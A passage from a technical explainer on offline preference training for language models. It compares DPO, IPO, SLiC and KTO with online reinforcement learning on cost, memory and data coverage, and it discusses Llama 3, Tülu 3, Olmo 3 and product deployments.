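Equal values of $\beta$ and $\tau$ don't restrain the policy equally, because DPO and IPO measure reward on different scales. The important difference is in the last row, where DPO reaches 100% at any value of $\beta$, while the developer's choice of $\tau$ still determines how far the policy moves under IPO.

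A fixed target can also leave the model more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same margin to the reference model's log-ratio on every pair, and the margin may be too small to reverse a strong initial bias. With $\tau$ at 0.25, the margin multiplies the ratio of chosen to rejected probability by 7.4. If the reference model wrote the rejected response 100 times as often as the chosen one, a policy with an IPO loss of zero would still write it about 14 times as often. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies a limitation that IPO shares with DPO. Both losses keep the ratio between two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but neither keeps the probability of each response near its original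 value.

### SLiC and KTO

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one until it is ahead by a set margin. The loss in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) is $\max(0, \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$, which is zero when the chosen response is at least $e^\delta$ times as likely as the rejected one (about 2.7 times when $\delta = 1$). A second term keeps training the policy to copy good example responses, which holds it near the SFT model without a reference model in memory. Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on about 64,000 comparisons of other models' summaries. Its win rate against human-written summaries rose from 45% to 83%, as measured by a ranking model fitted to the same comparisons. But the summaries kept getting longer during training, and the researchers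 needed the ranking model to pick a good stopping point.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a label marking the response as desirable or undesirable. The loss compares the response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with a baseline that estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Training pushes desirable responses above the baseline and undesirable ones below it. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's loss flattens at both extremes, so an example whose label the policy strongly contradicts has little influence, whereas DPO would give it a large weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this helps when the label is wrong but can make KTO neglect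 correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn.

KTO can therefore use a thumbs-up on one answer and a thumbs-down on an answer to a different prompt. DPO can use neither, because its loss needs two responses to the same prompt. KTO also tolerates very uneven numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses from a dataset, gave the remaining desirable ones more weight, and obtained a better 7-billion-parameter Llama model than DPO produced from the full set of pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, and KTO still scored slightly above DPO, although the difference was within the margin of error. These datasets began as preference pairs, so "desirable" meant only that a rater had preferred the response to its partner. The results show that KTO can learn without pairs, but the tests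 did not measure how well it learns from the labels users give to single answers.

### What the choice of loss and reference model changes

DPO, IPO and SLiC all train on the gap between the log-probabilities of two recorded responses. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) treat them as versions of one method with three settings: the shape of the loss, the base policy that adjusts the log-probabilities, and any constraint that keeps the trained policy near a starting point. DPO and IPO use the reference model as the base policy. SLiC uses none, which is equivalent to a base policy that gives every response the same weight.

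Their main theorem limits how far a trained policy $\pi$ can be from the ideal policy $\pi^\star$, which minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, $\pi^\star$ is the best policy from the derivation above. The bound is:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2} \cdot \frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

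Here $\epsilon$ is how far the policy's loss is above the minimum, $c$ is the curvature of the loss, $C$ is larger when the recorded responses are less representative of the ideal policy's, and $R$ is the largest gap between log-ratios. Curvature matters because very different policies can have almost the same loss where the loss is nearly flat. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the losses at gaps of 50 and 100 differ by less than 0.01, but the ratio between the two responses' probabilities differs by a factor of more than $10^{21}$. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it still separates the two gaps.

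Agarwal and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter model, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. With DPO's logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. With IPO's squared loss, quality improved at a similar rate at first and then stayed stable. At the end of training, the average gap was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the estimated curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. These results agree with the direction of the effect the theorem predicts but don't confirm its size, because at a gap of 73 the factor $e^R$ exceeds $10^{31}$ and the bound guarantees nothing. The test also covered only one task and one small model. A developer who stopped DPO at its peak would have avoided the collapse.

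The base policy affects the target more than the bound does. If the base is the reference model, the ideal policy starts from that model's probabilities and adjusts them for reward. Without a reference model, the ideal policy makes two equally good responses equally likely, even if the SFT model wrote one a thousand times as often as the other. Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but in the experiment it caused a small, consistent drop in quality with the squared loss. Developers who reuse public data may first have to create a suitable reference model. For a set of dialogues written by an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, so that the recorded text was at least typical of the reference model.

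### The condition behind the derivation

The algebra that connects DPO to RLHF holds for every possible response, but the DPO loss uses only the recorded ones. For both to lead to the same policy, the data must determine the reward of every response the policy might give, up to the constant for each prompt. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this assumption is not formalised in the original argument. In their own theorem, it appears as $C$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues state it as a requirement for IPO. Their proof that the loss has a single best policy assumes that the data can contain every response the reference model can give, and no others.

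The policy can give a response that never appears in the file any probability without changing the loss, as long as the ratios between the recorded responses' probabilities stay the same. The file also can't rank two responses unless a chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compared A with B and C with D, but never compared A or B with C or D, the file doesn't show whether A is better than C. Most preference files contain one pair for each prompt, which fixes only one reward difference among an astronomical number of possible responses. The network has to infer the other differences from what it learned on other prompts.

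## Why do companies choose the offline form, and where do they use it?

Developers train on recorded preferences mostly for practical reasons, even though the data leave the network to guess most reward differences. Offline training costs less to run, fits the pace at which people produce labels, and lets developers check the data before training. How much each advantage matters depends on whether the online alternative uses a frozen reward model or fresh human judgements.

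### The cost of writing responses

The responses in a DPO file are already complete, so the hardware can process all the tokens of each one at once. In online training, the model must first generate each response one token at a time, and the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token.

Ettinger and colleagues measured GPU use while building Olmo 3. When their reinforcement learning system generated text, its GPUs used 43% of their memory bandwidth but only 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model used about 43% of the arithmetic capacity of newer GPUs.

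For reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 servers generated responses and 8 trained the policy, but the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting for text. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation took about 5 times as much compute as training for this model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model, which used 7 servers for generation and 2 for training. The estimate of 14 matches the server counts if the training servers were idle 75% of the time, since 7 / (2 × 0.25) = 14. The same calculation for the larger model gives 10, so the estimate of 5 may be too low.

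DPO therefore cost much less than reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model. A full set of DPO runs, testing different learning rates, took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run. A run that lasted the whole 18 hours would use 1,152 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days. The team then continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and this continuation alone used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000. The extra training raised the score on IFBench, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 47.6 to 68.1.

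However, Olmo 3's responses were unusually long, averaging 14,628 tokens, because a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. A 300-token chat reply is about a fiftieth of that length, so online training for ordinary chat takes far less compute. Better engineering also narrows the gap. The first reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days, and a repeat on improved software took six. The new software started another response as soon as one finished and updated the model's weights without stopping responses in progress.

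Somebody also has to generate the responses in an offline file. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, two Qwen models each answered 200,000 prompts, and the DPO costs above don't include that work. But a developer can reuse the file in every later experiment, whereas each online experiment requires new responses. This difference affects how many experiments a team can run. Ettinger and colleagues report that the expense of reinforcement learning kept them from testing the full range of datasets and algorithms, and that they reused the smaller model's data mixture for the larger one to save time and compute. For DPO, they compared prompt mixtures using short answers, which take less compute, and generated long reasoning responses only for the three best mixtures.

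### Memory and settings

The standard PPO pipeline keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward a half-written response will earn. DPO needs only the first two. A common training setup takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one. PPO trains the policy and the value model and freezes the other two, so if each model has 8 billion parameters, it takes 288 gigabytes before any text is loaded. DPO trains only the policy and takes 144 gigabytes. Since the recorded responses never change, a developer can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them, and remove that model from memory, which reduces the total to 128 gigabytes.

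Newer reinforcement learning methods need fewer of these extra models. Olmo 3's method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and their average reward replaces the value model's prediction. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model. For maths and code, a program replaces the reward model. The generating servers still need their own copies of the policy, and open-ended chat still needs a judge model. Saving memory is therefore a strong reason to choose DPO over the PPO of 2022, but a weaker reason to choose it over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

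Online training also raises problems that training on a fixed file avoids. The software that generates text and the software that trains the policy can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so Olmo 3's training code multiplies each update by a capped ratio of the two probabilities. When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt, and the system must find other prompts to fill the batch. Ettinger and colleagues list seven changes they made to basic GRPO.

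With DPO, a developer mainly chooses $\beta$, the learning rate and how long to train. Those choices still matter. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important, and they also treated dataset size as a setting to tune. In the summarisation experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, DPO's quality peaked and then collapsed. But training too long with DPO wastes hours of computing, while the same mistake in an online run might waste days.

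### Labels that arrive in batches

A reward model can score a response almost immediately, but people take much longer. Suppose each training step needs 500 new comparisons, and 40 labellers spend three minutes on each one. Labelling then takes 37.5 minutes per step, so a run of 1,000 steps needs 26 days of round-the-clock labelling while the hardware mostly sits idle.

Large developers buy comparisons from annotation companies, which deliver them in batches. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* (2024), a commentary on how several large developers trained their chatbots that year, suggests that these batch deliveries are a main reason developers train in rounds. The other reason it gives is that a small early run shows whether the project is on track before all the data have arrived. By its count, Meta's Llama 3.1 went through six rounds of preference training, Llama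 2 five and Nvidia's Nemotron four.

The labels are also expensive. Interconnects estimates, partly from rumour, that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on preference data for the final Llama 3.1 model alone. At that price, developers want to use each comparison more than once, and a fixed file makes this easy as long as the model stays similar. The labels may not work for a different model. Interconnects reports that its author's former team at Hugging Face tried and failed to reuse one model's preference data for another, although only on a small data contract.

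People label responses slowly, which is a reason to avoid online training that needs fresh human labels. Developers can avoid that delay and still train online by using a reward model fitted to labels they have already paid for.

### Checking the data first

With a recorded dataset, people and programs can search for problems before training starts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, describes several checks on the data used after pretraining. Meta's researchers limited the share of examples with overused phrases such as "I apologize". They used language models to sort examples by topic and score them for quality and difficulty, and they removed near-duplicates. The two quality scores, one from a reward model and one from Llama, often differed, so the researchers kept an example if either score was high.

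Ettinger and colleagues checked Olmo 3's preference pairs in a similar way. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those in which a model revealed another developer's identity. They also removed prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks. They did not filter the rejected responses, because a flawed rejected answer can make the contrast more useful. For the chat version, they adjusted the lengths of the paired responses so that DPO would encourage concise answers. In online training, a developer would have to build the preference for concise answers into the reward and watch for side effects during the run.

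Filtering can also make a model worse. When Meta kept only the code examples that a Llama judge gave full marks, benchmark scores fell, mostly because the filter removed too many hard prompts. The researchers recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Even a well-filtered file shows only what the model will learn from, so the trained model will still write responses that nobody has inspected.

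Offline training also avoids testing a partly trained model on users. For most chatbots this is a small advantage, because online training can generate and score responses without showing them to anyone. The advantage is large when the reward depends on a real customer or transaction. For example, a support chatbot learning by trial and error might close a chat before solving the customer's problem.

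### Llama 3's repeated rounds

Meta used DPO for all its Llama 3.1 chat models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta chose a fairly simple combination of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO because it considered more complex reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and that answer becomes an example for fine-tuning.

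Meta therefore still generated a great deal of text and trained a reward model, but it avoided running generation and training as one system. Each could run on hardware suited to it, and a delay in one did not stop the other.

Interconnects quotes a member of the Llama 3 team as saying that this loop gave the best results in their tests, was easy to reproduce, and let people work independently on subjects such as code and maths, then send their data into the same process. Meta's code team, for example, continued pretraining a separate copy of the model on a trillion tokens, mostly code, and used this specialist model to collect better human annotations on programming. Another specialist, trained mainly on languages other than English, was used to collect better multilingual annotations. Each team could contribute a dataset without changing how the main model trained. In an online system,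 each team would also have to supply a reward that worked reliably throughout a shared run.

These explanations come from the people who made the choice, and the team member gives no figures. Interconnects attributes the decision mainly to engineering convenience for fairly new teams. It also says PPO-style methods can reach higher quality, a claim evaluated in a later section.

Llama 3's procedure, like the iterative DPO described earlier, repeats offline training in rounds. In each round, DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the improved models then help produce new data for the next round. More frequent rounds would let labellers catch a new fault in the model's responses sooner, but each round needs new labels, another training run and another evaluation.

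Meta also found that offline training with DPO on short examples alone did not harm long-document performance, as long as the fine-tuned model was already good at it. This was useful because people find it tedious to read and judge answers about very long documents, so Meta relied mostly on model-written examples for that skill. The researchers suspect DPO did no harm because it took fewer training steps than supervised fine-tuning, so the model had less opportunity to lose the skill.

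### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, which also built Olmo 3, used the same Llama 3.1 base models for its Tülu 3 project. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team built the preference pairs by comparing responses from its own fine-tuned model with responses from other models. The fine-tuned model's responses revealed its mistakes, and the other models' responses showed it alternatives it might rarely have written. The team published a separate preference dataset for each of the three model sizes.

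On benchmarks that the project chose and used to guide its work, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 65.1, while Meta's chat version of the same base model averaged 62.9. At 70 billion parameters, the averages were 76.2 and 74.1. An open project with AI-judged preferences could therefore match or beat Meta's chat models, at least on these tests. The comparison covers whole training recipes, so it is weak evidence about DPO alone. The smaller Tülu 3 did worse than Meta's model on some tests, including MMLU, where it scored 68.2 against 71.2.

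Olmo 3 shows more clearly what the preference stage adds. Ettinger and colleagues started from one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it with DPO, with 1,000 steps of RLVR, or with both in turn. These are the average results across ten benchmarks and the individual results on five of them.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
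|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 77.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 77.9 | 82.3 |

The offline stage added 2.6 points on its own, slightly more than the 1.8 from the far more expensive online stage. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.8-point difference may be noise. The benefit of combining them looks more reliable, because the two stages helped with different things. DPO did most for programming, while RLVR improved instruction following, which DPO had slightly worsened. On LiveCodeBench, DPO alone scored higher than the full sequence.

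Ettinger and colleagues also examined why DPO made a good starting point for reinforcement learning. They let each model attempt competition maths problems up to 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model. This matters for GRPO, where the learning signal for a response is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, every reward is zero, so every signal is zero too. If one of the eight is right, it gets a signal of 0.875 and each wrong response gets −0.125. The model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn from it through reinforcement learning.

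Offline data can supply those first successes because the responses can come from a stronger model. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a general advantage of training on outside responses, which can demonstrate behaviour that the model would not yet produce reliably. Olmo 3's DPO data came entirely from Qwen models, but the earlier comparison with copying suggests that the contrast within the pairs also mattered.

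Liquid AI kept the preference stage for LFM2, but JetBrains left it out of Mellum 2, as did the makers of most recent reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues name SmolLM3 as an exception.

### Offline preference training in products

A preference file is also easy for one company to hand to another. OpenAI added DPO to its paid fine-tuning service in December 2024, and Microsoft offered it for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. A customer uploads prompts, each with a preferred and a non-preferred response, and the provider trains a private version of the model. OpenAI also introduced hosted reinforcement learning, but for that the customer has to supply a grader that can score whatever the model writes. Many businesses have examples of good and bad replies but no reliable way to score new ones automatically. Both companies limit fine-tuning to particular models and retire those models over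 time, so the models a customer can train with DPO today may differ from those offered at launch.

Companies have also used DPO inside their own products, with mixed results. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that lets people change their social media feed by asking for, say, more cooking posts or fewer political videos. Meta used DPO to train a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to score how well each candidate post matches what the person has asked for, rather than to train the assistant's replies.

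People rarely press buttons such as "Show Less", so the first stage of training used labels from a group of larger language models. The second stage, DPO, used real user actions, plus pairs labelled by the same models where users had given no signal. Xu and colleagues repeat this stage to keep improving the scorer. They point out that DPO needs no separate reward model and no responses generated during training. Each run makes one pass through the data on 16 GPUs.

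DPO raised the scorer's accuracy from 98.2% to 98.9% overall, and from 74.9% to 79.4% on posts that matched the person's interests. The second gain is more useful, because so few posts in the test matched that a scorer could be highly accurate by rejecting nearly everything. The AI judges that labelled much of the training data also labelled the test, which could have inflated the results. On a separate set of 1,029 examples labelled by people, the final scorer's accuracy was 95.8%.

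In a live trial lasting several months, people using the full system dismissed 1.7% fewer posts and disliked 2.7% fewer than people using Meta's existing feed. The system also added new buttons and a new way of selecting posts, and the trial had no version without DPO, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from preference training.

DPO made a customer-support system worse. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at the company T-Tech to predict a support worker's next action, such as opening a procedure, clicking a button or sending a message. The model suggested actions, and workers accepted or corrected them. Each correction gave the researchers a natural preference pair, in which the worker's action was the chosen response and the model's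 suggestion was the rejected one.

When they trained on these pairs with DPO, the model's accuracy at predicting actions on past cases fell from 76.0% to 70.0%. A related method, anchored preference optimization, reduced it to 68.7%. Borovkov and colleagues suggest three likely causes, although they did not test them separately:

- The pairs came only from cases where a worker had stepped in, so they overrepresented difficult situations.
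- Many rejected suggestions were acceptable. In a sample of rejections, the researchers attributed 37.2% to personal preference or optional steps, such as a worker wanting to soften the wording of a message.
- Some corrections followed the same pattern again and again, such as clicking a button instead of sending a message. The model could lower its loss by choosing the common action more often, without learning when it was right.

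The corrections did help when the researchers added 40,000 of them to 170,000 ordinary examples and trained the model to copy the workers' actions. Accuracy on a test set of previously rejected cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed, at 71.1% compared with 71.3%. This suggests that the problem was more in how DPO used the feedback, or in the narrow set of pairs it trained on, than in the corrections themselves. Meta's feed system may have avoided this problem because judge-labelled pairs filled the gaps in its user feedback, but neither project tested that explanation.

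The version T-Tech deployed was trained with supervised fine-tuning. A second model, trained on workers' decisions to accept or reject actions, hands uncertain actions to a person. The system completed 45% of sessions without help and cut workers' active time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in the quality of support. Borovkov and colleagues would like to train on whole sessions instead of single actions, but they would need a simulated copy of the support software where the model could try actions safely and receive a reward for the outcome. Without one, they can train only on what workers and earlier models have already done.

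### What the closed laboratories disclose

Most of this evidence comes from open-model projects and from companies describing a single product. The makers of the best-known chatbots reveal much less. Lambert and colleagues found that, as of November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on ChatBotArena, a site where users compare chatbots, had publicly available post-training data.

OpenAI described InstructGPT's reward model and PPO training in detail in 2022. Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses against written principles, is an early example of the repeated rounds that Interconnects describes. Google has given partial details for its open Gemma 2 models. In the documentation for their main commercial models, the three companies have named broad techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, but they have not published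 complete recipes with the loss functions and the numbers of preference pairs and training rounds.

An outsider therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini goes through a DPO stage. A mention of reinforcement learning doesn't rule it out, since Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use both. OpenAI sells DPO as a service, but a method that suits customers with a few thousand preference pairs may play no part in training OpenAI's own models.

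## How much must the recorded data cover?

A preference file fixes the difference in reward only between responses that raters compared, and the network has to guess the rest. The guesses do little harm if the trained policy mostly writes responses like the recorded ones. Coverage measures how far this is true. It compares the probabilities of a target policy $\pi$ with those of the policy $\mu$ that wrote the recorded responses. The data cover $\pi$ with constant $C$ if, for every prompt and response:

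$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Suppose a good policy would always give a certain kind of answer, and $\mu$ gave it once in 1,000 responses. Then $C$ is at least 1,000. A file of 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 responses, so this kind of answer appears about 20 times, and only the comparisons that include it give direct evidence about its quality. If $\mu$ gave it once in 100,000 responses, there would be an 82% chance that the file didn't contain it.

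The ratio applies to whole responses because raters judge whole responses. Zhan and colleagues show that this makes coverage much harder to achieve. If the target policy is at most $C$ times as likely as $\mu$ to make each choice, it can still be $C^H$ times as likely to make a particular sequence of $H$ choices. They also prove that if the data is only guaranteed to cover individual steps well, a learner can, in the worst case, fall short of the best policy by an amount that more comparisons don't reduce.

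### A response that nobody judged

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A file of 20 pairs sampled from the model will omit C about two-thirds of the time. When it does, raters can compare only A with B. If they usually prefer A, training could produce either of these two policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | KL divergence from the reference |
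|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Low-C policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.38 |
| High-C policy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 10 | 3.8 |

For these pairs, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's, so both trained policies have the same loss. With $\beta = 1$, both imply that raters prefer A to B 91% of the time. But the high-C policy gives C, a response no one has judged, 89% of the time.

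The KL divergence of the high-C policy is ten times as large. This doesn't affect the loss, even though Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective with a KL penalty. To compute the divergence, a developer would have to average over responses sampled from the current policy, but DPO uses only the recorded ones.

RLHF does apply the penalty. When the high-C policy writes C, the developer subtracts $\beta \log 89$ from the reward model's score, because C has become 89 times as likely as before. The high-C policy would be optimal only if the reward model scored C higher than A by $6.1\beta$. When $\beta$ is 1, that is an implausibly large mistake. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a mistake of 0.61 points is enough, and the reward model has no data on C to prevent it.

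### Covering one policy or all of them

Theorems about offline training differ mainly in which policies the data must cover. Single-policy coverage requires a reasonable $C$ for one good policy, the one the developer hopes to match. Global coverage requires it for every possible policy, including terrible ones. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) uses an intermediate condition, local coverage, which requires the same for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

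In the three-response example, with the reference model as the source of the data, the three conditions give very different constants:

| Policies the data must cover | Smallest possible $C$ |
|---|---|
| The low-C policy only | 1.8 |
| Every policy with a KL divergence of at most 0.5 | 22 |
| Every policy | 100 |

The last value comes from a policy that always answers C. For a chatbot, the equivalent number is enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. To cover a policy that always writes this response, $C$ must be about $10^{30}$, and the reference model can write many responses that are even less likely.

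### How shared features reduce the requirement

These ratios treat every response as unrelated to the others, even though raters who dislike one rude reply will probably dislike another. A network represents responses by their shared features, so it can often judge a response that wasn't in the data.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x, y) = \theta^\top \phi(x, y)$. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, each either 0 or 1. In half the recorded pairs, both responses are long but only one is accurate. In the other half, both are inaccurate but only one is brief. No recorded response is both accurate and brief, so the ratio for a policy that always writes such answers is infinite. But the comparisons reveal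 each feature's weight, and the sum of the two weights is the reward of the missing combination.

Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by how well the recorded comparisons pin down the features of the target policy's responses:

$$\big\| \Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x, \pi^\star(x))] - v\big) \big\|_2$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages the squared feature differences within the recorded pairs, $\pi^\star$ is the target policy, and $v$ is a reference point. The reference point is needed because comparisons measure only differences in reward. If it is a long, inaccurate response, the value in the example is 2. If only one pair in 100 tested brevity, the value would be about 10. The data would still cover the target, but the developer would need about 25 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root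 of their number.

Zhan and colleagues extend the idea to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. For each function in the class, they divide its average error on the target policy's responses by its typical error on the recorded pairs, then take the largest result across the class. This maximum can be as large as the square root of the worst-case ratio if the class contains every possible function. It can be much smaller if the class contains only functions that give similar rewards to similar responses.

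DPO can benefit from shared features too. Song and colleagues construct a dataset that omits the best response but covers its features, and prove that DPO then gives the best response a positive probability without raising the probability of any recorded response. They don't claim that this always happens. It depends on the features, and a wrong assumption about them can cause serious errors. If brevity improves a casual answer but makes a medical answer dangerous, adding the two weights gives the wrong result for the missing combination.

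### Pessimism

When the data cover some responses poorly, a developer can account for the uncertainty by using a low estimate of each policy's reward, an approach called pessimism. Suppose policy A has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 0.3, and policy C has an estimated reward of 3, give or take 4. A greedy learner compares the estimates and picks C. A pessimistic learner compares the low ends of the ranges, 1.7 and −1, and picks A.

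Zhu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. They fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward modelling, and then collect all the weights that are statistically compatible with the data into a set $\Theta$. Each policy receives the lowest value that any weights in the set would give it:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta^\top(\phi(x, \pi(x)) - v)\big]$$

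The algorithm returns the policy with the highest $\hat{J}$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, this policy falls short of the target policy by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the coverage measure above, ignoring terms for confidence and the range of rewards. The data need to cover only the target policy, because pessimism keeps the algorithm from choosing policies whose good scores rest on weak evidence.

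They also prove that the plain method can fail where the pessimistic one succeeds. In a problem with only four responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1, while the shortfall of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. More data don't help the plain method if they leave out the response it has misjudged. For example, if there are 1,000 comparisons between A and B but only one between A and C, in which a careless rater picked C, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward it is allowed to have. Another 1,000 comparisons between A and B would not correct it.

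Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features, with only the final layer of weights left to learn. OpenAI trained the whole of InstructGPT's reward model, so its features changed during training. Zhan and colleagues remove this restriction. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose likelihood on the recorded comparisons is close to the best, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses. With high probability, its shortfall is at most:

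$$c \, C_r \, \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $C_r$ is the measure of coverage, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of reward functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. If the reference distribution is the one that produced the data, the learned policy also does at least about as well as the data on average.

The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little we learn from further comparisons when one response wins nearly all of them. It is then hard to tell whether that response is better by four points or by five. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of $\kappa$.

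No developer could run FREEHAND as written on a chatbot. Its last step searches over all policies and, for each one, over all plausible reward functions, a search that Zhan and colleagues describe as computationally hard in general. They suggest a workable version that turns the constraint on the reward function into a penalty. Zhu and colleagues point to the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training as another practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Researchers have since disagreed mainly about whether that penalty is strong enough.

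### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF when both learn from the same recorded pairs. They assume, in DPO's favour, that its implicit reward is close to the true reward, with an average squared error of $\epsilon$ on responses from the reference model. They then prove that if global coverage fails, a policy can satisfy this assumption and still have a value of minus infinity under the KL-regularised objective.

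Their proof uses three responses, of which the reference model can generate only two. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of both by only 0.01, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy's probabilities for those two responses then add up to 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third. The reference model never generates that response, so the KL divergence is infinite.

The infinity doesn't arise for chatbots, because a language model's output layer gives every response some probability, however small. If the reference model gave the third response a probability of $10^{-30}$, the same shift would add about 6.3 to the KL divergence, or 0.63 to the penalty. The policy might also write something terrible 9.5% of the time, but the resulting loss would still be finite.

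RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model's scores stay within some limit, between $-R'$ and $R'$. Developers can enforce such a limit by clipping or normalising the scores. Song and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the best RLHF policy then can't exceed $2R'/\beta$, so the data need to cover only the policies within that distance. With the same error $\epsilon$ in both reward functions, the guarantees are:

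$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)$$

Here, $J$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty. Since the local constant is never larger than the global one, the guarantee for RLHF is never worse, and RLHF achieves it without new human labels. The benefit comes from fresh responses and a bounded reward model.

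The improvement in the guarantee depends heavily on $\beta$. With scores limited to between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL limit is 20. In the three-response example, even a policy that always answers C has a KL divergence of only 4.6, so the local condition includes every policy and $C$ is 100 for both methods. The limit excludes the high-C policy only if $\beta$ is above 0.53, but Kim and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can have a moderate KL divergence and still write some response exponentially more often than the reference model does. They conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

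### HyPO

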